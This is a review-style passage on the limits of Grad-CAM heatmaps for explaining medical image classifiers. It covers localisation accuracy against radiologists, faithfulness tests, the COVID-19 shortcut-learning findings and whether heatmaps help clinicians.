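If a 14 by 14 map covers a chest X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block about 143 pixels across. If the X-ray spans 35 centimetres of the patient, that block is 2.5 centimetres wide, so a small tumour could fit inside a single cell.

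Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM's maps tend to be worse there. In *Multi-layer backpropagation of classification information with Grad-CAM*, Hong and Zhang applied Grad-CAM to several layers of VGG networks, using brain scans from one patient with multiple sclerosis. Maps from the second-to-last block showed so little activation that they were hard to interpret.

Some systems turn the Grad-CAM map into text. *IHRAS* describes software that writes reports on chest X-rays, using Grad-CAM to find the region that influenced the diagnosis and a second network to name the anatomy there. The paper presents the maps as a way for clinicians to audit the diagnosis and as meeting transparency requirements. But an error of one cell in the map could change "left lung" to "heart" in the report, and readers couldn't tell from the text how coarse the highlighted region was.

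### Taking a map on the tumour as confirmation

In *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules*, Dahes (2025) trained networks to classify mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. The best one, based on InceptionV3, classified 98.7 per cent of test images correctly. When it correctly identified a cancer, the Grad-CAM maps lay directly on the tumour, and Dahes took this as confirmation that the network had focused on the relevant pathology.

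A second network, based on ConvNeXt-Tiny, confidently classified some malignant cases as normal. Its maps for these errors showed no relevant activation. Dahes describes this as a kind of blindness that explains the failure.

A Grad-CAM map can't establish whether the network used a tumour in its prediction. The map can highlight the tumour without being faithful to the network's computation, and an area left blank may still have affected the score. If the map is for "normal", the tumour should be blank even if the network detected it and counted it against that class, because Grad-CAM's ReLU removes negative evidence. If the map is for "malignant", a blank shows only that the weighted sum of feature maps wasn't positive there. Replacing the tumour with healthy tissue and rerunning the network would be a better test of whether the tumour affected the score.

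The heads of these two networks add another difficulty. They take both the average and the maximum of each feature map. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the gradients of the class score with respect to channel $k$'s average and maximum. The gradient at each of the $Z$ cells is then

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{p_k}{Z}+\begin{cases}q_k & \text{at the most active cell}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

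Grad-CAM averages these gradients to $(p_k+q_k)/Z$ and applies the result to every cell. Suppose a channel's four cells hold 4, 3, 0 and 0, and the head uses only the maximum, with $q_k=1$. The whole score of 4 comes from the first cell. Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 1/4, giving 1, 0.75, 0 and 0, so the second cell is three-quarters as bright as the first although it contributed nothing to the score. On a mammogram, those two cells could cover a tumour and a patch of dense healthy tissue.

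The data also allow a shortcut that a heatmap would probably miss. Normal mammograms made up only 7.6 per cent of the collection, so Dahes added altered copies of them until normal images were 33.1 per cent of it. If the alterations left traces, such as a slight blur, a network could have learned to treat those traces as a sign of healthy tissue. There is no evidence that this happened, but heatmaps that highlight tumours can't rule it out.

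Dahes acknowledges that Grad-CAM shows which part of an image a model focuses on, but not why it makes its prediction, and that a model can focus on the relevant area and still be wrong.

*Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* makes a similar inference from Grad-CAM maps averaged in two batches of 200 random chest X-rays. The lungs stood out in the averages, so the researchers concluded that the model generally focused on the lungs and didn't use shortcuts near the borders. But averaging can hide a shortcut that affects only some patients. If 5 per cent of the maps had a value of 1 on a hospital tag in one corner and the rest had 0 there, that corner would average only 0.05.

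In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray classifier and found that 95 matched the expected region completely or partly, and 9 showed visible attention to artefacts. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review doesn't show whether the maps would help anyone notice a wrong one. The 9 with artefacts are arguably the most useful result, because they identify X-rays to use in further tests of the network.

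### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

In 2022, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led a study that measured how well heatmaps locate findings on chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported the results and warned that the maps may not be ready for clinical use.

The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how closely one expert matches another. The researchers compared seven heatmap methods and concentrated on Grad-CAM with a DenseNet, the combination that generally did best.

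They measured overlap with the reference outline and the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point of the map falls inside that outline. For the radiologists, the hit rate used the single point they considered most representative of the finding.

Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24.0 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4 per cent lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2 per cent lower. The maps were generally less accurate for small, elongated or irregular findings.

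Grad-CAM can locate a finding poorly even when the network detects it well. The network detected medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5 per cent of the time. (AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.) The map's coarse grid may explain much of this, since many of these devices are thin.

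Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces. Experts often disagree about where a finding ends. The radiologists' best average overlap was only 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

The researchers also found that the overlap tended to be higher when the network was more confident, and suggested that the maps might be safer to use in those cases. However, the rank correlation across all findings was only 0.285. Part of that correlation came from the method, because for this analysis they blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a threshold.

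These results measure agreement with radiologists, not faithfulness to the model. The researchers recognise this and say it is hard, if not impossible, to tell whether poor localisation comes from the network or the heatmap. They worry most that someone might reject a sound network because of a bad map. The opposite error may be more dangerous for patients. A network could rely on a shortcut and still score well if an unfaithful map happened to land on the lesion.

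Localisation can be even worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which method produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core.

### Comparing heatmaps with the average patient

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. As a baseline, they averaged the outlines of the abnormalities in the training and validation images and used the average as the heatmap for every test patient.

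The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map ranks the pixels inside the outline above those outside it. A perfect map scores 1. XRAI, the best of the eight methods, adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
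| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Grad-CAM's scores for locating pneumothorax didn't differ significantly from those of the average outline, which shows where the finding usually occurs, and it scored below the outline on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate findings when users want to know the location.

They also acknowledge that a faithful map could fail this test. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a network can use the tube as a sign of the condition. Much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area, so a map that correctly highlighted the tube would score lower.

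### Randomised weights and retrained networks

Arun and colleagues' other tests didn't use outlines. One was the randomisation test, which they ran on an InceptionV3 network, using SSIM to measure change. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less similar than the maps for two different patients typically are.

Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, but narrowly on pneumothorax, where its similarity after full randomisation was 0.430 against a threshold of 0.435. On pneumonia, its similarity was 0.369 against a threshold of 0.542. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it had failed the original version of this test on ordinary photographs. Its similarity fell below the threshold only once the researchers had randomised every layer.

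They then trained a second InceptionV3 and a DenseNet on the same data to see whether the maps would stay the same. The average similarity between Grad-CAM maps was below 0.5 in both comparisons for pneumothorax and above 0.5 in both for pneumonia. The 0.5 cut-off is just the midpoint of the scale. Grad-CAM's grid was only 10 by 10 cells, so a change in one cell could alter a large patch of the final map.

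Two networks may use different evidence from the same X-ray, so their heatmaps can differ without either being wrong. But if a hospital updates its software and the red patch for the same X-ray moves, a doctor can't easily tell whether the new network uses different evidence or the heatmap is unstable.

Researchers later applied the same four criteria to X-rays of the arm and shoulder and also found that no method met all of them. But Grad-CAM's results differed from the earlier ones. It passed both tests with retrained networks and failed the one with randomised weights. Passing a test on one kind of medical image is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass it on another.

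Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested faithfulness more directly by altering chest X-rays. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were less than 44.8 per cent correct. On a commercial prototype, the alterations lowered the AUC by 8.6 per cent without affecting the heatmap, so a radiologist could not have told from the heatmap that the predictions had become less accurate. The prototype may have used a method other than Grad-CAM, so this result isn't evidence against Grad-CAM in particular.

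### The COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it had learned.

The positive training images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken mostly from scientific publications and websites, while the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Shortcuts were easy to learn because anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis.

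DeGrave and colleagues first tested the network on X-rays from other hospitals, where it lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. Performance also dropped when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, which made infected patients with normal-looking lungs a less likely explanation. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* also attributes poor performance on new sources of COVID-19 X-rays to confounding features.

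The drop showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. To find possible causes, the researchers used pixel-level saliency maps and other heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the image edges, arrows added for publication, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

They also trained generative adversarial networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs in ways that matched real signs of disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The classifier usually assigned the altered images to the other class.

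The strongest evidence came from editing the X-rays. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction expected from the markers, and significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the network used the patient's position.

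The heatmaps were useful here because the researchers used them to form hypotheses, which they then tested on the network. If they had selected only the maps that highlighted the lungs, they could have concluded that the classifier worked as intended.

In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that heatmaps from relevance propagation matched areas that radiologists considered important. They still found signs of bias in the data when they compared internal and external results.

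Testing at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a network can rely on it and still pass the external test.

### Whether heatmaps help clinicians

Knowing how faithful a heatmap is doesn't show whether it improves a doctor's decisions. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports one of the few measurements of Grad-CAM's effect on those decisions. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

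The order of the readings makes this result hard to interpret. The radiologists had already seen every scan when they received the heatmaps, and that alone could have made them faster and more accurate. A fairer design would show half of the scans with heatmaps first and leave several weeks before the second reading.

The heatmap may also have revealed the network's answer. A radiologist who sees a red patch on a nodule can infer that the network probably found cancer, so the benefit could have come from a second opinion rather than an explanation. Distinguishing these effects requires a comparison group that sees only the prediction. Arun and colleagues cite a study by Sayres and colleagues that made this comparison for eye disease, with heatmaps produced by integrated gradients. Adding the heatmaps gave no improvement over the prediction alone.

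The CT study also had few cases in which a bad map could have misled anyone. The network missed or barely highlighted only about three to five lesions, mostly very small or faint ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about how heatmaps affect doctors when the network is wrong, which is the question that matters most for safety.

Clinicians don't always find saliency maps helpful. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave them the lowest average score of the explanations they tried. One complained that the map showed where the system was looking but not how confident it was. Another said it highlighted the obvious boundaries more than the nearby areas where surgery is most dangerous. These are opinions about usefulness, and the surgeons' decisions with the maps might have been better or worse than the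 ratings suggest.

### Current recommendations

In their 2026 review of computational pathology, Innani and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a preliminary check that a network responds to relevant tissue rather than pen marks, folds or traces left by the scanner. They want a further test before anyone claims that a highlighted region caused a prediction, in which the region is changed and the effect on the prediction is measured. The change should look realistic, so a blur or a fill made from neighbouring tissue is better than a black square.

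They distinguish whether changing the region affects the output from whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. Heatmap studies often merge these two questions, but a map can meet either criterion without the other.

The review also recommends reporting at least one gradient-based method and one perturbation-based method, and describing where the two disagree. This is a sensible minimum, though both could miss a shortcut that affects the whole slide. For example, covering one region at a time leaves a scanner's colour cast in place everywhere else. Tests across hospitals and scanners, which the review also recommends, are more likely to expose it.

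Innani and colleagues suggest that visual maps may be enough for a low-risk task such as pre-screening slides, but that high-risk uses should require several explanation methods and tests at several sites. They found few studies in their field that combined tests of causal influence, clinical concepts and robustness across sites.

Experts disagree about whether a medical network needs an explanation. DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that rated performance and generalisability as essential and explainability as recommended. For Grad-CAM, the panel's ranking seems safer, because a classifier that has performed well in a good clinical trial has better support than one with convincing heatmaps and no trial.

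The maps are still worth keeping as a quick check. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which describes a tuberculosis detector for chest X-rays, is an example of this modest use. The researchers looked at a few heatmaps from true and false positives and called the step exploratory because they had no outlines to compare the heatmaps with.

A developer can make hundreds of Grad-CAM maps in the time it takes to make a few occlusion maps. If some are red over a side marker, swapping the marker on those X-rays is an easy follow-up test, and a false alarm wastes only the time that test takes. The developer should still run the tests at other hospitals even if all the maps are red over the lungs.
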